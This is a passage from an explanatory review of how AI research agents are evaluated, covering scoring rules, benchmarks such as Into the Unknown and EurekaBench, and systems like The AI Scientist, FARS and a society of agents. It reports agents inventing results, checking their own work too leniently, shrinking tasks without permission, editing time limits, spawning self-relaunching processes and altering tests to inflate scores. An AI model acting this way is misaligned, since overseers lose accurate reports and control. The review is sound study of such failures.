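The AI ideas initially led the human ideas by 0.87 points on novelty but later trailed them by 0.17. Their scores fell significantly more than the human ideas' scores on all four measures, but the remaining differences between the two groups were not significant. The study therefore shows that the AI lead disappeared, but it doesn't show that the human ideas were better.

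Novelty scores fell even though the researchers had to keep each idea's core method. The review form defined novelty partly as bringing fresh insights, and a method that barely beats a simple prompt brings few. Reviewers who saw experiments also noticed missing baselines, high costs and weak results that nobody had raised at the proposal stage. In six of the AI projects, the researchers had used automatic grading instead of a planned study with human raters, but leaving those projects out did not change the conclusion.

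A proposal's novelty score had almost no correlation with the finished project's score, at −0.02 for AI ideas and −0.08 for human ones. Scores from a benchmark that grades only proposals, as *AlphaIdeaBench* does, may therefore be poor predictors of how novel the finished research would be. The AI ideas came from a 2024 model and covered only prompting, so the results may be different for today's agents.

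### Why significance arrives late

Graders can ask experts to forecast how influential a work will be. The excitement score in the table is such a forecast by reviewers. Forecasts made from a proposal are unreliable. The correlation between excitement before and after the experiments was −0.32 for AI ideas and 0.21 for human ideas.

Later use is better evidence, such as other researchers adopting a method, building on a finding or citing the paper. But it takes a year or more to appear, because they first have to read the paper, run their own studies and publish them. Lee and colleagues list citation counts as of September 2026 for the 15 papers that agents had to follow up. The seven papers submitted in 2026 had between 0 and 6 citations, and the researchers relied on the scientists' judgement that the work was worth building on. Four papers from 2018 had between 32 and 428. The paper with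 32 is in plasma physics and the one with 428 is in computational chemistry, so the gap may partly reflect the size of the fields.

Developers replace models within months, so few people would still use an agent by the time its work had gathered citations. Designers can instead have an expert choose a problem worth solving beforehand, so that the grader only has to decide whether the agent solved it.

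### Three ways to combine the scores

Suppose two papers are each scored out of ten for correctness, novelty and significance. Paper A carefully re-measures the dip in the middle and gets (9, 2, 2). Paper B offers a new explanation but leaves out a control, and gets (5, 6, 6).

| Rule | Paper A | Paper B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average with equal weights | 4.33 | 5.67 | B |
| Average with weights of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 | 6.2 | 5.4 | A |
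| Product of the three scores | 36 | 180 | B |
| Correctness of at least 6, then equal weights | 4.33 | Removed | A |

With a **weighted average**, the ranking of A and B depends on how much correctness counts. If novelty and significance share the remaining weight equally, the papers tie when correctness has a weight of 0.5. An average also lets high scores make up for a low one. A paper with invented results that would be revolutionary if true might get 1 for correctness and 10 for both novelty and significance. Equal weights would give it 7, ahead of both A and B.

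A **product** makes that harder, because one very low score pulls down the whole result. The invented paper gets 100 and loses to B. However, the ranking can depend on where the scale starts. Suppose two equally correct papers score (2, 8) and (3, 5) on novelty and significance. The first wins by 16 to 15. If the scale ran from 0 to 9 instead of 1 to 10, every score would be a point lower, and the second would win by 8 to 7.

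A **gate** is a minimum that a paper must reach before its other scores count. It suits correctness, since a new and important claim is worth little if the evidence doesn't support it. But a gate at 6 fails a 5.9 and passes a 6.0, although graders are rarely that precise. If a paper deserves a 7 and grading errors have a standard deviation of 1 point, it will fail about 16% of the time. Designers also need a second rule to rank the papers that pass.

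Qualities with equal weights may not affect a ranking equally, because a quality on which everyone scores the same cannot change the order. *AlphaIdeaBench* calculates its overall score as the plain average of 12 ratings, four each for validity, novelty and feasibility. With a strong model, nearly all the validity and feasibility ratings were close to 5, so the ranking mostly reflected novelty. A scaffold called CoI-Agent came first with 4.31, followed by SciMON with 4.29. If novelty had counted for half the score, SciMON would have led by 4.01 to 3.98.

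Reviewers who give a single overall score also weight the criteria, even if unintentionally. In the 2024 study by Si and colleagues, the overall score for a proposal correlated at 0.85 with excitement and 0.73 with novelty, but only 0.10 with feasibility. Once reviewers could see experiments, the correlations with soundness and novelty were similar, at 0.64 and 0.62. Model judges may give novelty less weight. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* cites earlier work that found AI-written reviews concentrate on technical validity and neglect novelty.

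### Into the Unknown: gates only

Lee and colleagues use no weights. In October 2026, they reported how nine agents handled 15 research directions from scientists, nearly all with links to US Department of Energy laboratories. The directions cover quantum computing, plasma physics, computational chemistry, materials science and scientific machine learning. In one, the agent must replace a rule of thumb in a model of atomic forces with a physically justified function.

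The agent receives the scientist's original paper with its code and data, and must deliver a follow-up paper, new code and logs. When an agent stopped, the researchers relaunched it to check its own work, up to five times. The scientists' conditions became two rubrics, one for integrity and one for the research direction. The agent sees all the conditions in advance. A model judge then applies three gates:

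1. **Integrity.** The paper contains no invented work or untraceable numbers.
2. **Completeness.** The required files and records are there.
3. **Sufficiency.** The work meets the scientist's conditions for success.

A submission is valid only if it passes every item at all three gates. None of the 135 submissions was valid, and 114 failed on integrity. In 90, the paper did not match its code, in 85, the numbers contradicted the recorded evidence, and in 68, the agent claimed work it had not finished. Many submissions had several of these faults.

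The table compares three ways of grading the same work. The first two columns give the share of rubric items passed. The other columns give the number of papers, out of 15, that passed, first when every item had to pass and then when 90% was enough.

| Agent | Integrity items | Direction items | Integrity gate | Completeness gate | Sufficiency gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 97.8% | 83.6% | 11, then 13 | 1, then 8 | 0, then 4 |
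| Claude Opus 5.5 | 90.4% | 80.0% | 4, then 9 | 0, then 4 | 0, then 3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 88.7% | 74.9% | 6, then 9 | 0, then 1 | 0, then 3 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 66.5% | 71.0% | 0 | 0, then 1 | 0, then 2 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 59.5% | 66.8% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 65.3% | 60.2% | 0 | 0, then 1 | 0 |
| Kimi K3 | 57.4% | 52.9% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 64.7% | 51.8% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GLM-5.3 | 54.4% | 44.3% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

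Under strict grading, all nine agents get a final score of zero. With the 90% rule, at most eight submissions could have passed all three gates: four from GPT-6 Astra, three from Claude Opus 5.5 and one from GPT-5.6 Sol. The item scores suggest that GPT-6 Astra is close to success and that the agents differ widely.

Strict grading is harsh partly because rubrics are long. An agent with an 83.6% chance of passing each of 20 independent items would pass all 20 only 3% of the time. Many of the failures were also in record-keeping. Required files or records, such as a timestamped plan written before the tests, were inadequate in 128 submissions, while only 83 missed the scientific targets. A zero therefore does not mean that every agent's science failed.

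The 90% rule is reasonable for missing files but hard to defend for integrity, where the one failed item might be an invented experiment. Item scores can also hide serious failures. Claude Fable 5 passed two-thirds of the integrity items, but all 15 of its papers failed the integrity gate, even at the 90% threshold.

The researchers also read 64 of the agents' trajectories. In 58, the agent was too lenient when checking its own work. Claude Fable 5, for example, planned experiments at two settings but left some of them out of its launch script. It built its completion check from the same script, so the check showed 41 of 41 runs finished although four planned runs had never started. In 34 trajectories, the agent noticed that it had missed a requirement and reported the shortfall instead of trying again. In 21, it reduced the scope of the task without permission.

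The 64 trajectories came from a pool of 105 submissions, an earlier count that still appears in several passages of the paper. In those passages, GPT-5.6 Sol is also the only agent to pass the integrity check, but the full table contradicts this.

### When the judge is also a contestant

GPT-6 Astra graded all 135 submissions, including its own, and came first. To check the judge, Lee and colleagues gave the scientists anonymous AI-written follow-ups to their own papers and compared the scientists' criticisms with the rubrics and the judge's verdicts.

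| What the scientists judged | Criticisms | Covered by the rubrics | Judge agreed, where covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the paper achieved its goal | 41 | 100% | 100% |
| Its main weaknesses | 133 | 94% | 83% |
| Its quality and impact compared with the original | 73 | 75% | 64% |

The perfect agreement in the first row may be weaker evidence of the judge's accuracy than it seems, because no submission met all the conditions. A judge that failed everything might have matched the scientists almost as well. Agreement was lowest on quality and impact. One scientist complained that the papers "do not tell a story". Another said that a paper summarised earlier work without saying how it motivated the new method, although the judge had given that paper high marks for its discussion of earlier work. Lee and colleagues conclude that experts still have to judge scientific merit.

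The second check was consistency. GPT-6 Astra gave the same overall grade in all four readings for 86.5% of 52 submissions, while Claude Opus 5.5 did so for 57.7%.

Neither check tests for favouritism. The scientists read papers by Claude Opus 5, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol but none by GPT-6 Astra, and a biased judge can still grade consistently. The judge passed Claude Opus 5.5 on more items than GPT-5.6 Sol, which is some evidence against a general preference for OpenAI's models. The simplest test would be to have Claude Opus 5.5 grade all 135 papers and see whether GPT-6 Astra still came first.

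### EurekaBench: accurate but not insightful

The October 2026 version of EurekaBench combines a gate with an average. In one problem, two models of a planned fusion reactor agree on how well it holds its energy but differ by a factor of two on the power it produces, and the agent has to explain why. Geng and colleagues first check that the agent's explanation respects basic assumptions of the field. If it breaks any, the combined score is zero. Otherwise:

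combined score = (accuracy points + insight points) / (accuracy tests + insight questions)

The insight points, which come from the experts' yes-or-no questions, estimate significance without waiting for citations.

| | Accuracy | Insight | Problems that failed the gate, of 26 | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 47.4% | 42.4% | 15 | 29.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 47.4% | 29.4% | 10 | 28.7% |
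| Claude Opus 5 | 42.9% | 36.2% | 15 | 27.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 41.9% | 25.9% | 17 | 19.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 42.7% | 26.9% | 16 | 18.4% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 29.9% | 24.4% | 15 | 14.6% |
| Kimi K3 | 28.8% | 25.2% | 16 | 12.9% |
| Human scientists | 48.8% | 69.7% | 0 | 63.7% |

On average, agents did not surpass human scientists at prediction, although the paper's abstract says they did. Claude Fable 5.1 leads GPT-6 Astra by 13 points on insight, but the gate reduces that lead to 1.1 points on the combined score because GPT-6 Astra broke the basic assumptions less often.

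Accuracy was a poor guide to insight. When two agents differed on both measures on the same problem, the more accurate one had the lower insight score about 40% of the time. In astrophysics, five agents had average accuracies between 67% and 70%, but their insight scores ranged from 34% to 63%. One reason is that agents often fitted the data and called the fit an explanation. In a problem about how worms search for food, an agent adjusted the strength of nerve connections until the simulation matched the target, then presented the result as the mechanism.

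Agents scored higher when they knew more about the grading criteria. On two problems, the researchers told Claude Fable 5.1 that a good explanation should also be useful for future research, which raised its combined score by 10 and 8 points through higher insight scores. Showing it the actual insight questions added 33 and 16 points. Geng and colleagues point out that scientists facing a real puzzle don't have a list of such questions.

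The insight score also includes work by the judges, who could run new experiments to see what followed from an agent's explanation. When the judges could use only what the agent itself had found and tested, Claude Fable 5.1's score fell from 42.4% to 22.7%. As in the rediscovery tests, a valuable insight that is not on the list receives no credit.

Expert reviews suggested that the model judges were sometimes too generous. A fusion expert ranked Claude Fable 5.1's reactor work above the other submissions they had read, but considered it closer to a master's student's work than a researcher's.

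## What have agents done in these environments since 2024?

In 2024, an agent could turn an experiment it was given into a paper for a few dollars. By late 2026, 936 agents were publishing studies on a shared server and reviewing one another's work. The systems in between started with very different material, so their results are hard to interpret without knowing what each one received.

### The AI Scientist

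The first version of Sakana AI's system, from August 2024, started from a code template that people had prepared, such as a script that trains a tiny language model on Shakespeare. They also gave it one or two sample ideas. It then worked through four steps:

1. **Ideas.** A language model proposed about 50 ideas and searched Semantic Scholar, a search engine for academic papers, to remove any that researchers had already published.
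2. **Experiments.** A coding assistant called Aider edited the template and ran it, with up to five rounds of experiments per idea and up to four retries after a crash.
3. **Writing.** Aider filled in a conference template section by section from its notes and plots.
4. **Review.** A model judge scored the paper.

*The AI Scientist* describes 12 runs, one for each pairing of four models with three topics. Each run took about 12 hours on eight GPUs. The table shows each model's totals across its three runs.

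| Model | Ideas judged new, of 154 | Ideas with working experiments | Finished papers | Cost per paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 146 | 83 | 83 | About $9 |
| GPT-4o | 136 | 69 | 45 | About $20 |
| DeepSeek Coder | 125 | 93 | 90 | About $0.33 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 108 | 72 | 72 | About $5 |

The developers estimated the cost at $10–15 per paper. That can only cover model use, because DeepSeek Coder's runs cost about $10 each, far too little to rent eight GPUs for 12 hours. GPT-4o lost a third of its papers at the last step because it often wrote files that would not compile into a PDF. The system's own reviewer gave Claude's papers average scores between 3.4 and 4.1, while human reviewers give accepted papers at a leading conference an average of about 6.

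Some results were deceptive. A few of the language-model ideas leaked upcoming text to the model, which made its predictions look better. An early version of the instructions required ablations, experiments that remove one part of a method at a time to see what it contributes. When the system had not run any, it sometimes invented a table of ablation results. The developers fixed this by telling it to include only results it had observed.

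When experiments ran too long, the system also sometimes tried to edit the code to extend the time limit instead of making the experiments faster. In one run it wrote code that relaunched itself, and the processes multiplied until a person stopped them. These cases show that an agent may change a limit as it would any other setting, but they aren't evidence of an intention to escape control, because the developers had barely sandboxed the system and editing code was its job.

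### An outside test

In *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist for Autonomous Research*, Beel, Kan and Baumgart (2025) tested the system on a topic they chose, reducing the energy that recommender systems use. They spent about 15 hours preparing the template, which they thought considerably limited the system's autonomy. The system labelled all 12 of its ideas as new, though some were well-known techniques.

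Five of the 12 experiments failed because of coding errors. That failure rate is no worse than in Sakana's own runs with GPT-4o, the model Beel and colleagues used, where about half of the ideas judged new led to working experiments.

The experiments that ran were often flawed. One idea was to save energy by testing a model on fewer splits of the data than usual. The system planned to compare two, three, four and five splits but always used two, and it never re-ran the standard method. Its paper reported that the new method performed better, although using fewer splits can only save energy. Four of the seven finished papers contained wrong or invented numbers, and at least one still had the placeholder "Conclusions Here".

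The system also changed its code little after its first attempt. It added an average of 529 characters to the 6,260-character template in the first round of coding and 21 in the fifth. Beel and colleagues spent $6 and about 3.5 hours of human work per paper. They tested one topic with one small dataset, so their failure rates are rough estimates, but the missing baseline recurs in much later systems.

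### FARS

Sakana's next version wrote its own starting code. It built a tree of experiments, tuned the settings, ran the planned tests and then the ablations, carrying the best version from each stage into the next. One of its three workshop submissions scored well enough for acceptance, but Yamada and colleagues list naive ideas, incorrect implementations and inaccurate citations among its common failures.

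Analemma's FARS involved less human selection. In *FARS*, Tang, Sun and colleagues (2026) gave the system nine topics, such as continual learning (learning new things without forgetting old ones), and let it explore beyond them. It started on 12 February 2026, according to *AI Scientist Mission Control (AIMC)* (2026), and ran for 417 hours on a cluster of 160 GPUs. It produced 166 papers, 94 of them outside the nine topics, for about $186,000, or $1,120 per paper. Unlike Sakana's figure, this includes the cost of the GPUs.

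FARS uses separate agents for ideas, planning, experiments and writing. After the main experiments, it checks whether the evidence supports the hypothesis. If not, it stops using compute on the idea and can write up a negative result.

Analemma kept the weak papers in the collection and recruited volunteers to review it. The volunteers had access to the code and logs, and wrote 282 reviews of 140 papers on a scale where 6 is the threshold for acceptance. The average paper scored 3.23, and no reviewer gave more than a 6. Of the 95 papers with at least two reviewers, two averaged 6. Another 14 papers got a 6 from their only reviewer.

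Reviewers criticised the experiments in 93% of reviews, including every review that gave a 6. The most common complaints were that the experiments used too few datasets and that the results might not hold in other settings. FARS was designed to write short papers, and reviewers were instructed not to penalise brevity, so the criticism is mostly about whether the papers had enough evidence for their claims.

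Two of the named reviewers also co-wrote the FARS paper, so the reviews are not fully independent. Reviewers also chose which papers to review. These choices might have raised the scores, which makes the low average more convincing.

### The Agentic Scientist

In October 2026, Sakana AI released a third system, which Lange, Grillotti and colleagues (2026) describe in *The Agentic Scientist*. Its parallel workers share a memory. In each cycle, one agent writes a hypothesis and a rubric for testing it, and another runs the experiment. The system then adds baselines and ablations and writes the paper, while a separate agent checks the claims against the data. Each task includes a program that scores every attempt, so the search has a fixed metric. The open-ended part is explaining what worked and why.

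One task concerned Doc-to-LoRA, a published method that converts a document into small add-on matrices so that a model can answer questions without rereading it. For long documents, the method makes matrices for each chunk of text and merges them, which can cause the facts to interfere with one another. In the test, the model had to recall one of up to four numbers hidden in a long text.

With Claude Opus 5, the system tried redesigning the network, adding training objectives and merging the matrices differently, but accuracy never exceeded 51.7%. Weighting the matrices by their relevance to the question raised accuracy to 90.8%, and two smaller changes raised it to 98.0%. The system concluded in its paper that the difficulty lies in choosing the right chunk, not in how the matrices are trained. The failed alternatives support this explanation, which makes the result closer to a scientific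 finding than a higher score alone would be. However, the explanation rests on one synthetic test, and Lange and colleagues leave open whether it holds elsewhere.

Another task was to improve how a small model was trained on maths problems. The best program raised the model's test accuracy from 47.8% to 68.0% by combining only published techniques. When the researchers used Kimi K3 for the same task, it changed the test procedure in two of three runs, for example by taking a majority vote over several answers. That raised the score without improving the training. Neither the scoring program nor the rubric detected these changes, and people found them only in a later audit. The instructions called for better training but did not require the test to stay the same.

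Lange and colleagues also ran 70 projects across five tasks and 14 combinations of model and scaffold. Papers by newer models generally scored higher with Sakana's Automated Reviewer, and the model mattered more than the scaffold. The reviewer is the lenient judge described earlier, so the higher scores are weak evidence that the research improved.

The system's conference paper involved much more human work. Researchers used a development version of the system to study a way of training networks without backpropagation, and ALIFE 2026 accepted the paper. The researchers chose the direction, wrote the constraints, checked every reference and changed a claim that the method "significantly exceeds" a baseline to say that it "performs on par". Before submission, they deleted about 11% of the generated text and added new text equal to about 18% of its length.

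### A society of agents

All these systems worked alone or in a single team. *AgentRxiv* (2025) proposed a shared server where agents in different laboratories could read one another's papers, and the Society of AI Scientists study tried this on a much larger scale. Its 35 laboratories produced 936 studies in twelve weeks. Maier reports that people supplied the hardware, budgets and topics but were not supposed to write code or edit papers. The agents kept a ledger that linked 1.92 million reported numbers to their supporting files.

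In the first laboratory, 20 of the 62 agents posted a total of 32 corrections to claims they had announced but not yet published, many within hours of the announcement. This is a marked change from the 2024 system, which rarely questioned its results. The incentives may have helped, since agents cited negative results as often as positive ones once both earned the same credit.

Only 22.6% of the studies supported their main hypothesis. That could reflect honest reporting, poor hypotheses or experiments too small to detect an effect. Agents habitually took null results as proof of no effect, which shows that they often could not tell these explanations apart.

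The study compared agents with people in two ways. One was a blinded test in which two Gemini models gave each of 202 agent studies and 202 matched human preprints a score out of 10. The table gives the agents' average score minus the humans'.

| Quality | Difference |
|---|---|
| Claims that match the evidence | +2.08 |
| Rigour of the experiments | +2.01 |
| Detail needed to reproduce the work | +1.27 |
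| Significance | −0.30 |
| Novelty | −0.39 |

Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists' outputs 'less novel' than human work* (2026) presented this as agents producing more rigorous research than humans. According to Maier, the agents' overall advantage came entirely from the first laboratory, which used a structured pipeline for replicating results. Papers from the other 34 laboratories did not differ significantly from the human ones. The judges read only the text, and text-only judges had failed the study's own scrambled-word check.

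The second comparison covered continual learning, the agents' largest topic. It compared 125 agent studies with 166 human papers that major conferences accepted in 2025 and 2026. Of the human papers, 90% introduced a new method, phenomenon, benchmark, metric or problem, and 76% presented a fix that beat the strongest baseline. The figures for the agent studies were 20% and 11%. Most agent studies only diagnosed a problem in a testbed the agents had built.

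The real gap in novelty is probably larger than the blinded scores suggest, because a model judge may not recognise a reused idea. But it is probably smaller than the gap between 90% and 20%, because conferences select for new contributions and nobody filtered the agents' studies that way. Comparing those studies with rejected human papers on continual learning would help separate the two effects.

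### Habits that recur

The table brings together behaviour from these systems and from the environments in earlier sections.

| Habit | Where it appeared | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Committing early | A shadow-evaluation agent settled on a method after 5 of 42 planned hours; Society agents who saw one another's scores crowded around an early leader | Kimi K3 deleted its own earlier improvements in the training-speed contest |
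| Running small experiments | The AI Scientist, FARS, ResearchArena, shadow evaluations | None clear |
| Adding caveats instead of experiments | Shadow evaluations; Into the Unknown, where agents often reported a missed requirement and moved on | None clear |
| Stopping early | Shadow evaluations; chip-design agents, which used a median of 19% of their time | GPT-5.6 Sol spent its full budget; Claude Fable 5 kept working on the speedrun for almost nine days |
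| Inventing or misreporting results | The AI Scientist, MLR-Bench, ResearchArena, FARS, Into the Unknown | Shadow evaluations, ScientistTwo |

Two of the exceptions come from the training-speed contest, probably because the agents could see from a score when an old idea had stopped helping and whether more work was improving the result. But the chip-design agents also had a score and still stopped early, so feedback is not the whole explanation.

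Some experiments are small because the system's designers limited them. Sakana chose tiny templates to save computing, and Analemma told FARS to write short papers. But agents in the shadow evaluations had far more money and time and still tested their ideas on small datasets. GPT-5.6 Sol did the same with a different scaffold. Running small experiments is therefore the agent habit with the strongest evidence, although a fixed compute limit can also force a careful agent to run them.

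Caveats can also arise because review comes after the experiments have finished. In The Agentic Scientist, one reviewing agent may ask the writer to narrow its claims at that stage, when the writer canneasily answer an objection with new data. The shadow-evaluation agents could run more experiments after each review but usually narrowed their claims anyway.

Engineering failures have declined the most. In the outside test of the 2024 system, nearly half of the experiments failed, while the agents in the shadow evaluations fixed almost every technical problem without help. Invented references also seem rarer. FARS's reviewers mentioned them in 5.7% of reviews, and Nam and colleagues found none among 1,814 references in ScientistTwo's papers.

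Some agents still change the rules they are supposed to work under. The 2024 system edited its time limit, and Kimi K3 edited its test two years later. In both cases the agent could edit code that should have been protected, so designers could prevent much of this by keeping limits and tests outside the agent's workspace.

### Why reports of fabrication conflict

The reports differ widely on Claude Opus 4.8. Kirgis and colleagues found no significant reward hacking in the model's shadow-evaluation runs, but none of its 15 papers in *Into the Unknown* passed the integrity gate.

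Much of this comes from what counted as a failure. Kirgis and colleagues looked for attempts to mislead the grader. The integrity gate fails a paper for a single untraceable number, even if the cause was carelessness. The threshold also matters in FARS's reviews, where reviewers described at least one integrity problem in 44.0% of reviews but recorded a formal violation in only 16.7%. They treated 16 of 21 reports of invented results as violations, but only 22 of 64 flaws in experimental design.

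The absence of fabrication in the shadow evaluations is encouraging, but two main papers are too few to show that the rate is low. FARS's reviewers recorded violations in 28% of papers. If that were the true rate in the shadow evaluations, both main papers would be clean about half the time (0.72² = 0.52).

Agents may also invent results when they have no acceptable way to report a failure. Sakana's system made up ablations when its instructions required them, and it stopped once the developers asked only for observed results. Claude Code in MLR-Bench also invented results after experiments crashed, despite instructions not to. FARS can publish negative results, but some of its papers still contained invented results, so letting agents report failure may reduce fabrication but does not eliminate it.

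In the shadow evaluations, the main agent caught its subagents' errors during the work, but in Into the Unknown, agents checked their own work and were usually too lenient. An agent that misunderstood a requirement while doing the work is likely to misunderstand it again while checking.

ScientistTwo's clean record comes from tasks that are easier to audit. Nam and colleagues gave it 107 problems from recent papers, each with a published result to beat, and it succeeded on 86. Re-running the code confirms most of the claims in a paper about beating a published result, whereas a paper that explains a phenomenon contains many separate analyses, each of which can go wrong. Google audited its own system, although its earlier audits did find faults in ScientistOne's papers.

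Grading the two shadow-evaluation papers with the integrity rubric from Into the Unknown would show how much of the conflict comes from definitions. If the papers failed because of untraceable numbers or mismatched code, the two studies' findings about how Opus 4.8 behaves would largely match. If they passed, the longer runs or closer checking would be a more likely explanation for the conflict.

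## Why are scores hard to compare across models and time?

Definitions are only one reason two studies of Claude Opus 4.8 can disagree. The studies also used different questions, budgets, scaffolds and graders, and any of these differences can change a score by more than the gap between two models.

### Different questions, tools and budgets

Two agents given the same topic, but no specific question, can study different questions. If one measures a known effect on more models and the other looks for its cause, the first may score higher only because it picked a safer question. In ResearchArena, each agent chose its own question on every topic, so the average scores reflect both research ability and the choice of question.

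A benchmark's tasks can also change while its name stays the same. FIRE-Bench has 30 core tasks and ten added later from other fields, on which most agents scored much lower. An agent that averages 46 on the core tasks and 20 on the added ones averages 39.5 across all 40, a drop of 6.5 points with no change in the agent.

An agent's scaffold can affect its score as much as its model does. Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Automating ML for Science*, gave four agents eight H200 GPUs and 12 hours to improve the best published models on 20 scientific benchmarks. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest average improvement, at 10.4%, and Codex with GPT-5.4 had the lowest, at 4.4%. The researchers then added instructions for generating ideas, managing experiments and working through checklists, which raised the average improvement to 20.1% for Opus and 8.1% for Codex. Opus gained 9.7 percentage points,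 more than its original 6-point lead over Codex.

Those averages also depend heavily on two benchmarks. Opus improved one by 64.4% and another by 46.4%, which together contribute (64.4 + 46.4) / 20 = 5.5 of its 10.4 points. A different selection of benchmarks could have produced a very different gap.

Agents with equal budgets may also put in different amounts of effort. Opus worked for nearly all of the 12 hours, while Codex started a long script early and waited for it to finish. Spending differed just as much between GPT-5.6 Sol and the Opus agents in the shadow evaluations. A test can fairly penalize an agent for using its budget poorly, but readers need to know both the limit and the amount spent.

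### How many runs it takes

Suppose that an agent's scores have a standard deviation of 25 points from run to run, and that one agent is really 5 points better than another. The formula for sizing planted effects gives the number of runs needed per agent:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 25² / 5² = 392

Two agents would need 784 runs, which would cost about $2.4 million at the shadow evaluations' maximum budget. That whole study had five runs. With five runs per agent, a test can reliably detect only gaps of about 44 points or more.

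A spread of 25 points is plausible for open-ended work, since Claude Code's runs on one FIRE-Bench task had a standard deviation of 47. Scores vary less between runs on agent benchmarks with many small tasks. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) estimates that about nine runs per agent are enough to detect a 2-point improvement, and 36 runs are enough to detect a 1-point improvement.

Evaluations in this field commonly use three runs, which is often too few even with a fixed metric. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) compared coding agents on the same models. The weaker of two agent-model combinations came out ahead in 28–44% of possible draws of three runs each. Telling apart the two most different agents on the same model would take about 66 runs of each.

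A paired design, in which both agents attempt the same questions, reduces the number. Some questions are harder than others for everyone, and that part of the spread cancels out when a grader compares two agents on one question. Suppose that question difficulty accounts for 20 of the 25 points and luck within a run for 15 (20² + 15² = 25²). The paired comparison then needs:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2 × 15² / 5² = 141

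That is 141 questions, with one run per agent on each. This takes far fewer runs, but no expert-graded test has had nearly that many questions.

### When the judge changes

Developers update model judges, and researchers replace old ones with newer models. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) measured how this affects scores by having old and new versions of several judges grade the same machine learning proposals with the same instructions. The table shows how far the average score moved, in standard deviations. The 48 anchors are a fixed reference set that includes sound and flawed proposals.

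| Change of judge | Shift on the 48 anchors | Shift on a wider pool |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | 0.31 more lenient | 0.33 more lenient |
| Gemma 3 to 4 | 0.30 stricter | 0.11 stricter, possibly zero |
| Mistral Small 3.1 to 3.2 | 0.65 more lenient | 0.45 more lenient |
| GPT-5.4 to 5.5 | 0.45 stricter | 0.73 stricter |

Contrary to a common assumption, newer judges were therefore not consistently stricter. The average also hides the worst failure. The new Mistral judge gave 93% of the pool the same score, and 59% of the proposals in the top 30% changed. It still wrote a specific justification for each proposal, so someone reading a few of its reviews could easily have missed the problem.

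Switching to another company's judge also changes the scale. *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?* (2026) compared three companies' models on 300 ICLR 2026 submissions. Gemini's scores were the most generous, even for some rejected papers. The OpenAI and Claude models gave papers chosen for oral presentation lower scores than human reviewers did.

A newer judge may not be more accurate. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) reports 18 comparisons, each between a judge and the next version or size up, on general questions with known human preferences. Only two showed a reliable gain in accuracy, both from replacing a very small model with a slightly larger one.

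### Correcting a comparison with old papers

Designers can measure drift by having every new judge regrade the same anchor papers. For example, if one judge graded the first agent's papers last year and a new judge grades the second agent's papers today, the new judge would also regrade the 20 anchor papers.

| | Old judge | New judge |
|---|---|---|
| Ten weaker anchors | 4.0 | 3.8 |
| Ten stronger anchors | 6.0 | 7.4 |
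| All 20 anchors | 5.0 | 5.6 |
| First agent's papers | 4.2 | |
| Second agent's papers | | 4.5 |

The second agent scores 0.3 higher than the first, 4.5 to 4.2, but the new judge also scores the anchors 0.6 higher on average. Subtracting 0.6 gives the second agent 3.9, which is 0.3 below the first.

This correction assumes that the new judge raised every paper equally. In fact it raised the strong anchors and slightly lowered the weak ones, and both agents' papers are weak. Converting the second agent's score by its position between the two anchor groups gives:

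4.0 + 2.0 × (4.5 − 3.8) / (7.4 − 3.8) = 4.4

The second agent leads again, by 0.2. Real judges also shift unevenly. Gemma 4 was 0.80 standard deviations stricter than Gemma 3 on the proposals human reviewers had rated lowest, but 0.43 more lenient on those they had rated highest.

The finer correction can fail too. If the shifts have a standard deviation of 1 point across papers, their average over 20 anchors has a standard error of 1 / √20 = 0.22, as large as the second agent's lead. A new judge may also reverse the order of two papers, and no formula based only on their scores can undo that. For both Qwen and Gemma, a straight-line correction explained less than 8% of the variation in how far individual proposals' scores moved. Anchors written only by people can't show whether the new judge favors AI-written prose more than the old one did.

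Regrading the first agent's papers with the new judge avoids most of these problems. This is easy with a model judge if somebody kept the papers. Anchors are more useful when the graders are people, because regrading takes them much longer.

People's standards can also change over time. Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, had 63 researchers at Duke University rate AI-generated ideas twice, typically about three weeks apart. Each researcher also rated one human-written idea both times, without knowing that it would return. Between the two rounds, the team tuned its AI system to the first ratings. The system seemed to improve, but the improvement disappeared once the team subtracted the change in the repeated idea's rating. That change was 0.44 points out of 10, with a margin of error that included zero, so the experiment is clearer evidence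 that the gain was fragile than that standards shifted.

### Novelty expires

A finding can only become less novel as more work is published. A fix for the position problem might be new in January and routine by December, so a grader who searches the literature in December will give it a lower score, even if the agent finished in January. An agent that runs in December can also read about the January fix and build on it.

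Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* that the web keeps growing, so scores from the same evaluation are no longer comparable a year later. Agents speed up this growth by publishing their own work, such as the 166 papers from FARS and the 936 studies from the Society of AI Scientists. Designers can limit the agent's and grader's searches to material from before a fixed date. However, Ding and colleagues found that only 38% of the 24 systems they surveyed reported any method of checking novelty, so for many systems readers can't tell what the novelty claim is based on.

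During training, a newer agent may also have learned an answer that an older one had to work out, and judges can have the same advantage. The new Qwen judge recognised 29% of Zhang and Yang's proposals, while the old one recognised 12%. Zhang and Yang call this their weakest finding, because the recognised papers were also older and better rated.

### Do judges favour their own family?

A judge may prefer text from models made by the same company. If a judge rates those models above others, that doesn't prove bias, because the models may be better.

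In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) separated the two explanations by having four families of open models judge one another's answers to general prompts. On the obvious test, Qwen looked strongly biased and Yi hardly at all. They then compared the support each family's answers received from its own judge with the support from the other three judges. All four judges favoured their own family, by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points. One likely reason is familiarity, because judges could predict text from their own family more easily.

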